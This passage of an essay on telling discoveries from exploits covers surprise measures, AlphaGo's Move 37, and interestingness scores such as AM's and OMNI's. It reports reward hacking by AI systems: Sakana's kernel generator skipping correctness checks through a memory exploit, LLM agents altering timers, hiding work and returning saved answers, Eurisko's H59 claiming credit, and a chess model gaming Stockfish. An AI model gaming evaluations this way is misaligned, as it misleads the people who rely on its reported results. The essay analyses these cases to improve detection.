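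The correction is sensible, but it makes the measure flag fewer results in the regions where optimizers are most likely to find something nobody has checked. A low score far from the archive may only mean that the model's predictions there are uncertain, which is a reason to examine the result.

### Surprise as difficulty of explanation

Some psychologists doubt that surprise needs a prior expectation. Foster and Keane, in *Predicting Surprise Judgments from Explanation Graphs*, point out that a person who tosses a coin expects heads or tails, but a person watching television at home has no expectation about whether a rock will come through the window, and would still be surprised if one did. A theory that measures surprise as the change from prior to posterior beliefs therefore needs an account of where the prior came from. In some models, people work out afterwards what they could have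 expected, but Foster and Keane object that this still makes surprise depend on expectations.

The parcel firm was missing an expectation in this way. Its regression predicted driving times but not whether every parcel would be delivered, because nobody had thought to ask about that.

Foster and Keane propose that surprise is a person's estimate of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. If you find your wallet missing from your pocket on the way home, you are surprised, but you can easily imagine that you dropped it or somebody stole it. You would be more surprised to find your belt missing from your jeans, because that is much harder to explain.

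They had tested this in earlier experiments with short stories that had alternative endings. In one, Rebecca swims at the beach, dries herself and notices that her skin has turned red or, in the other version, turquoise. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 7, and some also wrote down the first explanation that came to mind. As predicted, they rated endings without a ready explanation as more surprising.

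Foster and Keane built a program, EAMoS, to predict these ratings from the written explanations. It removes common words such as "the", reduces the rest to their roots and makes each root a node in a graph. It links consecutive roots in an explanation, and connects the first to the story's setting and the last to its outcome. Four explanations for the red skin were that the water was cold, that Rebecca was cold, that she had sunburn, and that she had been sunburned through the water. These give five nodes (setting, outcome, water, cold and sunburn) and eight links, if repeated links count once. Predicted surprise rises with the ratio of links to nodes and falls as the explanations reuse more of the story's words.

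The program's ratings correlated with people's at 0.77 across 18 story endings and 95 participants. This is impressive for such a crude calculation, but the program can't think of explanations, so people had to do the difficult part of writing them first. Some of those people also gave the ratings. The experiments were about readers of short stories, and engineers who check an optimizer's output may react differently.

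For reviewers, ease of explanation has one clear advantage over improbability as a measure of surprise: it can cover features that nobody put in a model. It also leads people to ask how a result came about, as Feldt and Hodjat did. But one of them found an exploit and the other a discovery, so the difficulty of explaining their results did not indicate which was which.

Ease of explanation would also miss exploits that have a plausible innocent explanation. A busy reviewer might accept the tunnel plan's short driving time because tunnels have no traffic lights or junctions. Similarly, the missing wallet is not very surprising because theft and carelessness are both easy to imagine, but the owner still doesn't know which one happened.

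Asking reviewers for a testable explanation would therefore be better than asking how easily one comes to mind. The parcels should arrive earlier if the tunnels really are quicker, but they won't if the trackers have stopped counting.

### Move 37

Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol was unexpected according to an explicit model and hard to explain. DeepMind wrote in its account of the 2016 match, published by Google, that the move "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". The professional player Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, says this figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations.

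The figure presumably came from the policy network, the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves. Silver (2016) says the version that learned from human games gives a probability to every legal move. According to Google's *AlphaGo*, DeepMind trained this version on 30 million moves by human experts, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. It was therefore a model of which moves to expect from a human player. A separate value network predicted who would win.

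A probability of 1 in 10,000 is a surprisal of 13.3 bits. With 36 stones already played on a board of 361 points, a player choosing at random would have picked that point about once in 325 tries, so the model gave it a probability some 30 times lower than random choice would. But the model must also have given tiny probabilities to many terrible moves. All the moves at or below 1 in 10,000 could together have a probability of up to about 3%, so a human expert might play one of them more often than once in 10,000 turns. As Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, says in the Google Arts & Culture piece, anyone can play an original move by playing at random.

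Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators initially thought the move was a mistake. One of them, Michael Redmond, briefly took the stone off the demonstration board while he checked that it was in the right place. Manning's *AlphaGo*, a textbook chapter on building Go programs, quotes him saying he still did not really understand how the move worked. A reviewer who judged moves by how easily they could be explained would have had good reason to flag this one before there was any reason to trust it.

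The first evidence that the move was good came from the rest of the game. Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it, and AlphaGo won. The American Go E-Journal reported him as saying that AlphaGo had been confident of victory from the middle of the game, when professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. That confidence is weaker evidence than the win, because it came from the program that had chosen the move. The rules of Go determined the win, and they define success for both players, which leaves little room for a gap between the specified and intended objectives. Still, one win can't show that a particular move was good, since a player can win despite a bad move or because the opponent makes a worse one.

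AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) provides a better check on the move itself, because it analyzed the game with KataGo, a Go program that DeepMind did not make. KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. The two programs use similar methods and could make the same mistake, but their agreement makes it much less likely that the move was just a quirk of AlphaGo.

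Other AlphaGo moves changed how professionals play, which is closer to Grace and Maher's idea of transformation. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, describe an early corner invasion that players had long considered a mistake because it gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out some of the usual follow-up moves, which gave the opponent less influence. At least one professional had already tried the new version in an official game. Professionals risk their own results when they adopt a move, so adoption is some evidence of the move's quality, although fashion can also play a part.

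Two other moves in the same match show that improbability and a win, even together, are weak evidence that a move was good. According to DeepMind, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and he won that game. But Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond reviewed the game carefully and was convinced the move "didn't actually work". It succeeded because AlphaGo responded with a fatal mistake. AlphaGo also made a strange move early in the fifth game. After AlphaGo's win, Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, wrote that the move had seemed to be an error but might have been a good new idea.

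## GPU programs that ran faster than the hardware allows

AlphaGo's model of human play rated Move 37 as very improbable, but that didn't make the move illegal. Hardware limits set a firmer expectation. A chip can move only so many bytes and do only so many calculations per second, so an engineer can work out the shortest time a job could take. If a program's measured time is shorter than that, something is wrong. Graphics chips (GPUs) are a good test of this expectation because language models now write programs for them and are scored mainly on running time.

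### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, and CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing kernels. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote kernels automatically. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translated operations from PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, into CUDA and then improved the code by evolutionary search. The system generated 40 kernels per operation. An evaluation program compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed the kernel. The system gave the language models earlier correct kernels as examples for writing new ones.

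The operations came from KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks. The system matched or beat PyTorch's speed on 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks. A few speed-ups were far larger, including more than 50 times for multiplication by a diagonal matrix and 128.5 times for a sequence of operations that began with a 3D convolution.

Outsiders who ran the kernels could not reproduce the gains. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown, and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI blamed a subtle bug in Sakana's code. Sakana issued a correction within days. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes Sakana's admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in some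 cases. According to a copy of the statement in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana credited a reader called @main_horse, apologized, and said it had made the evaluation more robust.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains how KernelBench allowed this kind of fault. The benchmark ran the reference program before the generated kernel, so a kernel could return the correct answer the reference program had left in memory instead of calculating it.

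### Flawed tasks

Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), appeared in September and reports a separate problem, flaws in the tasks. A new version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 times when the flawed tasks were left out. The appendix lists 88 flawed tasks, including some whose output hardly varied and some whose PyTorch version did needless work.

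On one of these tasks, the generated kernel achieved a 124-fold speed-up. The task averages a set of numbers into a single value and then applies softmax, which rescales a list of numbers to add up to 1. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the kernel used 1 regardless of the input.

Another was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, with a speed-up of 51 times. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, but the PyTorch version did a full matrix multiplication. The generated kernel multiplied each row of the other matrix by the matching diagonal number. For matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, this takes a million multiplications instead of a billion.

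Both kernels compute what the task asks for, so whether they are exploits depends on what the designers wanted. Someone who needed to multiply by diagonal matrices would welcome the second kernel. Sakana wanted evidence that its system could write better GPU code, and comparing against a wasteful baseline exaggerates the improvement.

The revised evaluation tests kernels with several input settings and starting states, and measures time in more than one way. Language models also screen the kernels before they run. After tuning on sets of 30 kernels, the models were right about compilation 82% of the time, memory access 80% and numerical accuracy 73%. Screening at this accuracy saves testing time but can't replace the tests.

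### The shortest possible time

The February paper gives its results as speed-up ratios, which cannot show that a kernel broke a hardware limit, because even a 50-times speed-up may be possible if the baseline was slow enough. To check a claim against the hardware, a reviewer needs the kernel's running time and an estimate of the work it has to do.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from Nvidia, calculate the shortest possible time as

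T_min = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes ÷ bytes per second).

A GPU can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two limits how fast a program can run. *CUDABench* (2026) reports that the Nvidia A40 can do 37.4 trillion calculations and move 696 billion bytes per second. On that GPU, calculation takes longer than moving the data only if a program does more than about 54 calculations per byte.

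Suppose a GPU adds two vectors, each containing 67,108,864 four-byte numbers. It must read both vectors and write a third, which moves 3 × 4 × 67,108,864 bytes, or about 805 million. It does only one addition for every 12 bytes moved, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. At 3.35 terabytes per second, the job takes at least 805 million ÷ 3.35 trillion seconds, or 0.24 milliseconds.

| Reported time | Speed-up over a usual time of 1.0 ms | Memory traffic required | Possible on this GPU? |
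|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 ms | 1 | 0.8 TB/s | Yes |
| 0.26 ms | 3.8 | 3.1 TB/s | Yes |
| 0.05 ms | 20 | 16.1 TB/s | No |

A time of 0.05 ms would need almost five times the available bandwidth, so either the program did not do the work or the timing is wrong. A reviewer can reject this result without reading the code.

A time of 0.26 ms is physically possible. The program may read memory in a better way, which would be a discovery, or it may have saved the answer during the correctness check and copied it while the timer was running, which would be an exploit. Copying reads one vector and writes one, which takes at least 0.16 ms, so a slightly inefficient copy could take 0.26 ms. The hardware limit rules out times that are too short, but a program that stays within it may still be an exploit.

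Even a time below the limit needs checking, because the limit may be wrong. An earlier run can leave data in the chip's small, fast cache, so the next run doesn't have to fetch them from main memory. Lin and colleagues therefore clear the cache before every timed run. A GPU also calculates faster with two-byte numbers than with four-byte ones, so a limit based on four-byte arithmetic may be too high for a program that uses two-byte numbers.

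A task may also need less work than it seems to. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a KernelBench task that multiplies matrices, reduces each row to its maximum, and then subtracts the mean of that single number. The result is always zero, so language models often wrote kernels that skipped the multiplication and filled the output with zeros. The paper says this could count as a valid optimization but excludes the task from its evaluation. A speed limit calculated with the multiplication included would flag these kernels even though their output was correct.

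For these reasons, Lin and colleagues treat a time below the limit as an "audit signal" and review both the kernel and the calculation of the limit.

### Submissions that the benchmarks rejected

SOL-ExecBench has 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. It scores a kernel by how close it comes to the limit. If T is the kernel's time and T_b the time of an already optimized baseline, then

score = (T_b − T_min) / [(T − T_min) + (T_b − T_min)].

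A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one at the hardware limit scores 1. If the baseline for the vector addition took 1.0 ms, a time of 0.26 ms would score 0.97. A time of 0.05 ms would score 1.33, which is impossible for a kernel that actually does the whole addition, if the limit is right.

Lin and colleagues ran language-model agents on all the problems and rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total. They attribute the rejections to checks during the run and a language model that reviewed the code.

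| Exploit | How it made the kernel look faster | Rejected | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Calculated with shorter numbers and converted the result back | 259 | Stricter limits on numerical error |
| Altered timer | Replaced the functions that measure time | 134 | Checking that those functions are unchanged |
| Hidden work | Put work in a queue that the timer did not cover | 100 | Banning extra queues |
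| Saved answer | Stored the correct output and returned it later | 67 | Changing the inputs' memory addresses, and code review |
| Other | Mostly hid work elsewhere or skipped it after the first check | 29 | Counting threads, repeated random tests and code review |

Many of these exploits could produce times that are possible on the hardware. For example, an altered timer can report 0.26 ms as easily as 0.05 ms. The team also has people review every kernel proposed as a new baseline, because new exploits keep appearing.

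*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* tests the limit as a detector more directly. Its agents used three OpenAI models on 59 KernelBench problems, with 40 attempts per problem in each set-up. The first check flagged any kernel more than 10% faster than the limit. A language model then reviewed the code along with a description of the expected work, and a third check looked for kernels that only called existing library functions.

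The hardware check rarely flagged anything, because most exploits were too slow to exceed the limit. According to the paper's text, the three checks together removed between 7 and 314 attempts per set-up, although one of its tables lists 345 library-only attempts in a single set-up. These library-only programs gave valid answers, but the experiment was about writing new kernels. The counts also depend on a language model's judgement of the code.

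In one set-up with GPT-5.2, filtering the results with all three checks lowered the average speed-up from 5.34 times to 2.85 times. Agents that found an exploit tended to reuse it in later attempts. When agents using GPT-5-mini were told not to cheat, the reviewer labelled fewer attempts as gaming in two set-ups and more in two others.

A large speed-up over PyTorch is a poor substitute for checking a kernel against the hardware limit. Across the workloads in SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speed-up over PyTorch and its distance from the limit. A kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the shortest possible time. A reviewer who ranked kernels by speed-up would check many of these early, though their speed is well within what the hardware allows.

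### What still passed

A kernel can run at a believable speed, pass the usual tests and still give wrong results on other inputs. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) examined five benchmarks and optimization systems, including KernelBench, and found that none varied the input's shape or number type when scoring correctness. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* estimates that KernelBench overstated the rate of correct kernels by 31%.

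*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) applied stricter tests to 213 kernels that Sakana's archive marked as correct. All of them failed at first, mainly because they were designed to accept only four-byte numbers. Not counting failures caused by that restriction, 43 (20.2%) still failed. Of these, 37 could not handle other input shapes, nine mishandled extremely small numbers, and four gave inconsistent results; some failed more than one test. Only one kernel returned wrong values on ordinary inputs.

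Most of these failures look more like narrow programming than cheating. A kernel written for one input shape is useful to someone who needs only that shape. It becomes an exploit if the designers wanted a general kernel and the test used only one shape, but its running time is the same in both cases.

The reviewer in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* also deliberately accepted faulty kernels if they had only "minor issues", such as storing a network's weights without checking whether they had changed. The paper argues that these faults hardly affected speed and that an agent could have fixed them if it had received the review. Accepting such kernels is reasonable when comparing speeds, but an engineer would still have to fix them before using them.

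### Speed-ups that survived the checks

Some of the gains were real. With exploits and library-only programs removed, the best kernels in the same study were on average 3.91 times as fast as PyTorch across all 59 problems. The hardware limit averaged 7.46 times, so a gain of this size is physically plausible. The study also reviewed Sakana's archive without rerunning the kernels, and accepted a kernel for 52 of the 59 problems. The accepted kernels had an average speed-up of 1.13 times, based on Sakana's own timings.

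Sakana's revised paper reports speed-ups of up to 2.5 times under its stricter evaluation. Sakana also timed some of the kernels on input shapes that the search had not used. Kernels for two simpler operations lost speed on the new shapes, but those for a block of ResNet, an image-recognition network, kept their advantage. The ResNet result is better evidence of a discovery than the original speed-up, because the search could not have tuned the kernels to those shapes.

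An engineer can also check whether a speed-up has a believable cause. One method in the February paper was fusion, which combines two operations in one kernel. On a ResNet model, the system fused an addition with the next step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, for a reported speed-up of 1.32 times. If two separate kernels did these operations on the vectors in the earlier example, the first would read two vectors and write their sum, and the second would read the sum and write the final result. Together they would move five vectors' worth of data, which takes at least 0.40 ms. A fused kernel would move only three, which takes at least 0.24 ms, so fusion could make this job up to 1.67 times as fast if memory is the bottleneck. Profiling tools can measure how much data a kernel moves, so an engineer can test this explanation.

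## Interestingness scores and the programs that gamed them

How interesting a result can be has no physical limit like the one on a GPU program's speed. Researchers who want a program to look for interesting results have to write a score themselves or get one from a language model. Interestingness scores have been used since the 1970s to rank finished results and to decide what a search should try next. A search guided by a score can also exploit the score's faults.

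### How AM rated its concepts

Douglas Lenat's *AM* (1976) describes a program, also called AM, that developed mathematical concepts without a set goal. Lenat, then at Stanford, gave it 115 simple concepts, mostly about sets, and 242 heuristics, or rules of thumb for what to do next. Each concept was a record with slots such as "definition", "examples" and "worth", which was a number from 0 to 1,000. AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and worked on the one with the highest priority unless the user stepped in.

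Each task came with reasons, and the heuristic that proposed a reason also gave it a rating R. The priority of a task was

priority = min(1, √(ΣR²) / 1000) × (0.2 W_action + 0.3 W_slot + 0.5 W_concept),

where the Ws are the worths of the action, the slot and the concept. Lenat's example is the task of checking examples of prime numbers. The worths are 100, 700 and 800, so the second factor is 630. Four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500 make the first factor 0.648, and the priority is 408. Lenat admitted that he had no justification for this exact formula.

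The reasons contained most of AM's criteria for interestingness. One heuristic was to broaden any test that objects rarely pass, and the rating for this reason was three times the ratio of failures to passes. When AM compared 244 random pairs of lists, the lists were equal in only two pairs, so the rating was 3 × 242/2 = 363. The same kind of broadening turned equality of sets into "has the same length as", an early form of number. Other heuristics favoured symmetry, usefulness in conjectures, links to concepts already rated as interesting, and concepts that AM kept rediscovering.

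AM went on to define multiplication and prime numbers, and conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorization. On its own, it found no mathematics that people didn't already know. When Lenat gave every concept the same starting worth, AM did noticeably worse but still worked.

The priority formula could also count the same reason twice. AM stored reasons as English phrases and could check only whether two phrases were identical. If the task about primes had a single reason rated 400, its priority would be 252. If another heuristic added the same reason in different words, the priority would rise to 356, although there was no new reason to do the task.

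### Ritchie and Hanna's critique

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as a case study of a wider problem in artificial intelligence. They argued that researchers were writing large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which gave others nothing stable to build on. They found AM's techniques somewhat obscure despite its performance. Graeme Ritchie later proposed criteria for judging creative programs.

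The objection also applies to AM as evidence for interestingness scores. If outsiders can't tell what each rule did, they can't tell whether the scores led AM to prime numbers or the concept was more or less built into the rules. Lenat conceded that parts of his description were sloppy, and that the rules he had listed separately were about 150 pieces of code, some very large. He maintained that the control structure worked as he had reported.

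Lenat's *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper on AM's successor, explains why he thought AM had worked. AM created concepts by altering short programs in the language Lisp, and short Lisp programs often happen to define useful mathematical ideas. Seen this way, he wrote, it was "much more like a fluke that AM worked". As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, fewer of the alterations produced anything useful. AM could use its scores to pick the best candidates, but the scores couldn't make up for a shortage of good ones.

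### Eurisko and the heuristic that took credit

Eurisko treated its heuristics as concepts, so it could rate them, alter them and create new ones. It kept two scores for many of the things it studied. For the energy gun in a war game about spaceships, one score measured its worth as a weapon and the other its worth as a subject of study. Both started at 500. The weapon score fell to 100 because ships with energy guns kept losing simulated battles. The study score fell only to 400, after Eurisko spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and found little.

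In the war game tournament, each player designed a fleet within a fixed budget, following more than 100 pages of rules. Most players brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and won in 1981. After the organizers changed the rules, Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

Many of the winning ideas were loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat called the findings loopholes rather than insights into naval design, but he was happy with them because he wanted to win. Whether they count as discoveries or exploits depends on whether the goal is to win, as Lenat's was, or to have the game reward realistic fleets.

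Eurisko also produced an exploit that Lenat did not want. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, soon had a worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what H59 did so well, so he monitored it. Whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Unlike Ventura's imaginary RASTER, H59 gamed a score in a working program.

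The fault was hard to fix because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it. This protects the scoring from tampering, but it would not have closed the loophole about crews, which Eurisko used without changing the game's rules.

H59's high worth score was a useful flag because it led Lenat to look at the heuristic. But the false score also did harm inside the program, because Eurisko generally preferred heuristics with higher worth and so gave H59 more influence. Lenat also reviewed the fleet-design runs after every 12 hours or so of computing, deleting heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the tournament win.

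### Four formulas and a falling robot

Later researchers proposed measures that don't depend on hundreds of hand-written rules. To compare them, suppose a designer wants a two-legged robot that walks, and scores each trial by how far forward its head is after two seconds. Some tall robots exploit the score by falling on their faces, while others score just as high by discovering a fast skipping gait.

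Data mining, the search for patterns in large tables, has many interestingness measures. One of the most common is lift. For a rule "if A, then B" it is

lift = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)].

A lift of 1 means that A and B occur together as often as they would by chance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 trials have a high score. The robot falls in 50 trials, and 45 of those have a high score. The lift is 0.045 / (0.05 × 0.1) = 9. If the robot skips in 20 trials and 18 of those have a high score, the lift is also 9.

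Lift is objective in that it depends only on the data, but that includes how common the pattern is. Suppose falling spreads until, of the next 1,000 robots, 800 fall, 800 score high and 760 do both. The lift drops to 1.2, although robots that fall now score high 95% of the time instead of 90%.

Avi Silberschatz and Alexander Tuzhilin argued in the 1990s that interestingness also depends on the user. They proposed two subjective measures, unexpectedness and actionability. A pattern is unexpected if it changes the user's beliefs, which can be written as

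unexpectedness = Σ wᵢ |dᵢ(after) − dᵢ(before)|,

where dᵢ is the strength of a belief and wᵢ its importance. Suppose that the designer has two equally important beliefs. One is that high-scoring robots stay on their feet, with a strength of 0.95, and the other is that they step with alternate feet, with a strength of 0.90. The falls reduce both to 0.50, for an unexpectedness of 0.425. The skipping robots reduce only the second belief, to 0.70, for an unexpectedness of 0.10.

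A pattern is actionable if the user can do something useful with it. Both results are actionable, since the designer can repair the score after seeing the falls and can build the robot that skips. Actionability is hard to compute, so Silberschatz and Tuzhilin suggested unexpectedness as a practical substitute. They also allowed for "hard" beliefs, which no evidence can change. If a pattern contradicts a hard belief, the user should suspect the data, much as an engineer would suspect a measurement that exceeds a GPU's speed limit.

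Jürgen Schmidhuber's compression progress is a version of his curiosity reward. An observer stores its experience in compressed form and keeps improving the compressor. The reward is the number of bits that an improvement saves on the same data:

progress = (bits needed by the old compressor) − (bits needed by the new one).

Suppose the old compressor needs 900 bits to store any unusual trial. A falling robot moves much like a toppling pole, so once the observer learns this pattern, it needs only 300 bits per fall, 600 fewer than before. Skipping is more complicated and still takes 600 bits, 300 fewer than before.

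Jean-Louis Dessalles, a cognitive scientist, compares how hard an event is to produce with how hard it is to describe:

unexpectedness = C_w − C_d.

Here C_w is the generation complexity, the length in bits of the shortest account of how the event could come about, given the observer's understanding of the world. C_d is the length of the observer's shortest description of the event. In Palm's lottery example, with 6 numbers out of 49, every draw has a C_w of about 23.7 bits. The draw 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 might take only 5 bits to describe, so its unexpectedness is almost 19 bits, while that of an ordinary draw is near zero.

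If the designer thinks that about one design in 4,096 could reach the robots' high score, C_w is 12 bits. The description "it fell over" might take 3 bits, and a description of the skipping gait might take 7.

| Measure | Falling robot (exploit) | Skipping robot (discovery) | Why the fall scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 9 | 9 | Falls and high scores occur together |
| Change in beliefs | 0.425 | 0.10 | Both beliefs about high scorers turn out to be unreliable |
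| Compression progress per trial | 600 bits | 300 bits | Falling is regular and easy to learn |
| Dessalles's unexpectedness | 9 bits | 5 bits | The score seemed hard to reach, but the fall is easy to describe |

The exploit scores at least as high as the discovery on every measure, but a different exploit could reverse the order. Feldt's braking controllers relied on a number that overflowed in the computer's memory, which takes longer to describe than a fall. Dessalles's measure also depends on what the designer understands. Once the designer knows that any tall robot will topple without help, the high score seems easy to produce, so C_w might drop to 4 bits and the unexpectedness of the fall to 1 bit.

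The change in beliefs separates the two results most clearly, because the designer believed that successful robots stay on their feet. That belief is part of the intended objective but missing from the score. People have many such unwritten beliefs, so asking reviewers which ones a result contradicts could help them find an exploit.

### OMNI asks a language model

In *OMNI* (2023), Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune proposed getting these unwritten beliefs from a language model. They argued that "interesting", "worthwhile" and "novel" are hard to define and harder to measure, but that a model trained on large amounts of human writing may have learned what people mean by them. They also wanted to avoid hand-written measures because optimizers find ways to satisfy them without producing anything interesting.

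OMNI chooses training tasks for a reinforcement learning agent. It first estimates learning progress to exclude tasks the agent has mastered or can't yet learn. This still leaves countless minor variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. OMNI therefore prompts a language model with the tasks the agent already does well, uses it to pick which of the others would be interesting, and prioritizes those.

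The team tested OMNI in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. In Crafter they added many repetitive tasks and many that were far too hard. Agents trained with OMNI learned more of the interesting tasks than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone. This is good evidence that a language model can recognize tedious tasks that researchers planted, but the experiments did not test whether it can recognize exploits.

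In a later version, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model also writes the code for new tasks and their environments. The archive of earlier tasks is too long to fit in one prompt, so the system retrieves the tasks most similar to each new one. A language model then judges whether the new task is interesting compared with them. The paper gives a second reason for this check, that evaluating a good solution is often easier for models than producing one.

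Both versions rate the task, not how the agent solves it. In OMNI-EPIC, the generated code also determines whether the agent has succeeded. If that code has a fault, an agent could exploit it even on a task that the language model correctly rated as interesting.

Asking a model what is interesting may also add little to a search, as AutoDiscovery's comparison of rewards suggested.

### Training a program to compose surprising chess puzzles

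The most detailed record of a program optimizing a measure of surprise is *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), from Google DeepMind. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues trained a language-style model on 4.4 million puzzles from the chess site Lichess, then used reinforcement learning to make its puzzles more counter-intuitive.

A position had to meet two conditions to count as a puzzle. The best move had to give a much better chance of winning than the second-best, so that the solution was unique, and the solution had to be counter-intuitive. For the second condition, the team used the chess engine Stockfish, which searches a position to greater and greater depth. If Stockfish finds the winning move only after a deep search, a person might overlook it too. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026), a follow-up with a different kind of generator, gives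 the formula as

r = 0.8 × (depth / 50) − 0.1 × (value of captured piece / 9),

where depth is the point at which Stockfish first finds the solution. A position passes if r is above 0.1. If the winning move captures nothing, Stockfish must need a depth of at least 7. If it captures a queen, which is worth 9, the required depth is 13, because players look at such captures first.

Feng and colleagues chose the weights by trying many combinations on 84 positions that people had labelled as counter-intuitive or not. On 41 further positions, the score had an average precision of 0.74, compared with a little over 0.5 for random ordering. That is reasonable for such a simple formula, but slightly inflated because the team also used these 41 positions to choose between versions of the score. On Lichess puzzles, the score correlated moderately with difficulty (0.34) but hardly at all with popularity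 (0.02).

During reinforcement learning, the model received 1 point for a position that met both conditions, 0 for any other legal position and −2 for an illegal one. The final version produced far more qualifying puzzles:

| Source of positions | Share that met both conditions |
|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 0.22% |
| Best of the four models trained only on Lichess puzzles | 0.40% |
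| Lichess puzzles | 2.1% |
| Model after reinforcement learning | 2.5% |

The first attempts had gone badly. With only a small bonus for variety, the reward rose close to 1 within several hundred training steps, meaning nearly every position qualified. But the model kept producing the same puzzle, and with more training it produced mostly illegal positions. A larger bonus prevented the repetition, but the boards filled with pieces and the reward never rose above zero.

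The team then required each new puzzle to differ from earlier ones by at least six changes to the board. The model did this by changing pieces irrelevant to the solution, so the boards differed but the winning idea was the same. In other runs it added queens and knights, which raised both the reward and the variety score. More than 30% of its puzzles then had more of some piece than a chess set contains.

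The model also exploited Stockfish. In some positions the losing side could give a series of pointless checks, which made the position more complicated for the engine but no more interesting for a person. These positions violate the assumption the measure is based on, that whatever delays Stockfish will also surprise a player.

Feng and colleagues added several filters and penalties:

| Fault | Remedy |
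|---|---|
| One puzzle repeated | No reward for positions too close to earlier ones, or generated with too little variety |
| New boards with the same solution | The first move of the solution must also differ |
| Too many pieces | No reward if any piece exceeds its starting number |
| Unrealistic positions | A penalty for moving away from the original model, and 100,000 real puzzles mixed into training |

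The piece rule cut the share of positions with oversized sets from over 30% to about 5%. Together the filters kept training stable for about 5,000 steps. Each filter addresses a fault someone had already noticed, usually by looking at the boards. The 2026 follow-up kept the two conditions and used a very similar filter for variety.

Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3. All the puzzles met both conditions. The booklet in the last row contains puzzles that experienced players selected from the highest-scoring output of several methods.

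| Source | Creative | Counter-intuitive | Fun | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.05 | 2.22 | 2.74 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 2.53 |
| Trained model, selected by score | 2.10 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 2.28 |
| Booklet, selected by people | 2.48 | 2.12 | 2.56 | 2.59 |

The trained model's puzzles were rated higher than the Lichess puzzles on everything except realism, so the reward did improve something people value. The booklet was rated higher still, probably partly because humans selected its puzzles, although it also drew on other methods of generating them. Its small lead over the chess books in creativity is well within the spread of the ratings. Feng and colleagues concluded that a high reward does not guarantee creativity, and that human experts have to make the final judgement.

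### Reading a score and optimizing it

Nearly every position qualified in one of the worst runs, while the run that ended at 2.5% produced puzzles that experts liked. A score can therefore be a fair guide to some results and useless for others, depending on how the search produced them.

Suppose a generator produces one trick position, such as a board with pointless checks, in every 100,000. Tricks always pass the test, and ordinary positions pass 0.2% of the time. After each batch, training changes the generator so that its next batch has the same proportions of tricks and ordinary positions as the positions that passed.

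| Batch | Tricks among all positions | Tricks among positions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 71% |
| 3 | 71% | 99.9% |

After the first batch, a reviewer will find only one trick in about 200 passing positions and could reasonably trust the test. Two batches later, almost everything that passes is a trick, although the test and its threshold haven't changed. Real training is more gradual, but it also tends to produce more of whatever passes most easily.

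Evidence that a measure works on ordinary results therefore doesn't show that it works on the results of a search that optimizes it. The average precision of 0.74 came from positions in books, on Lichess and in the early model's output, before reinforcement learning began. To find out how well the score works on the trained model's puzzles, someone would have to label a sample of them and recalculate the average precision.

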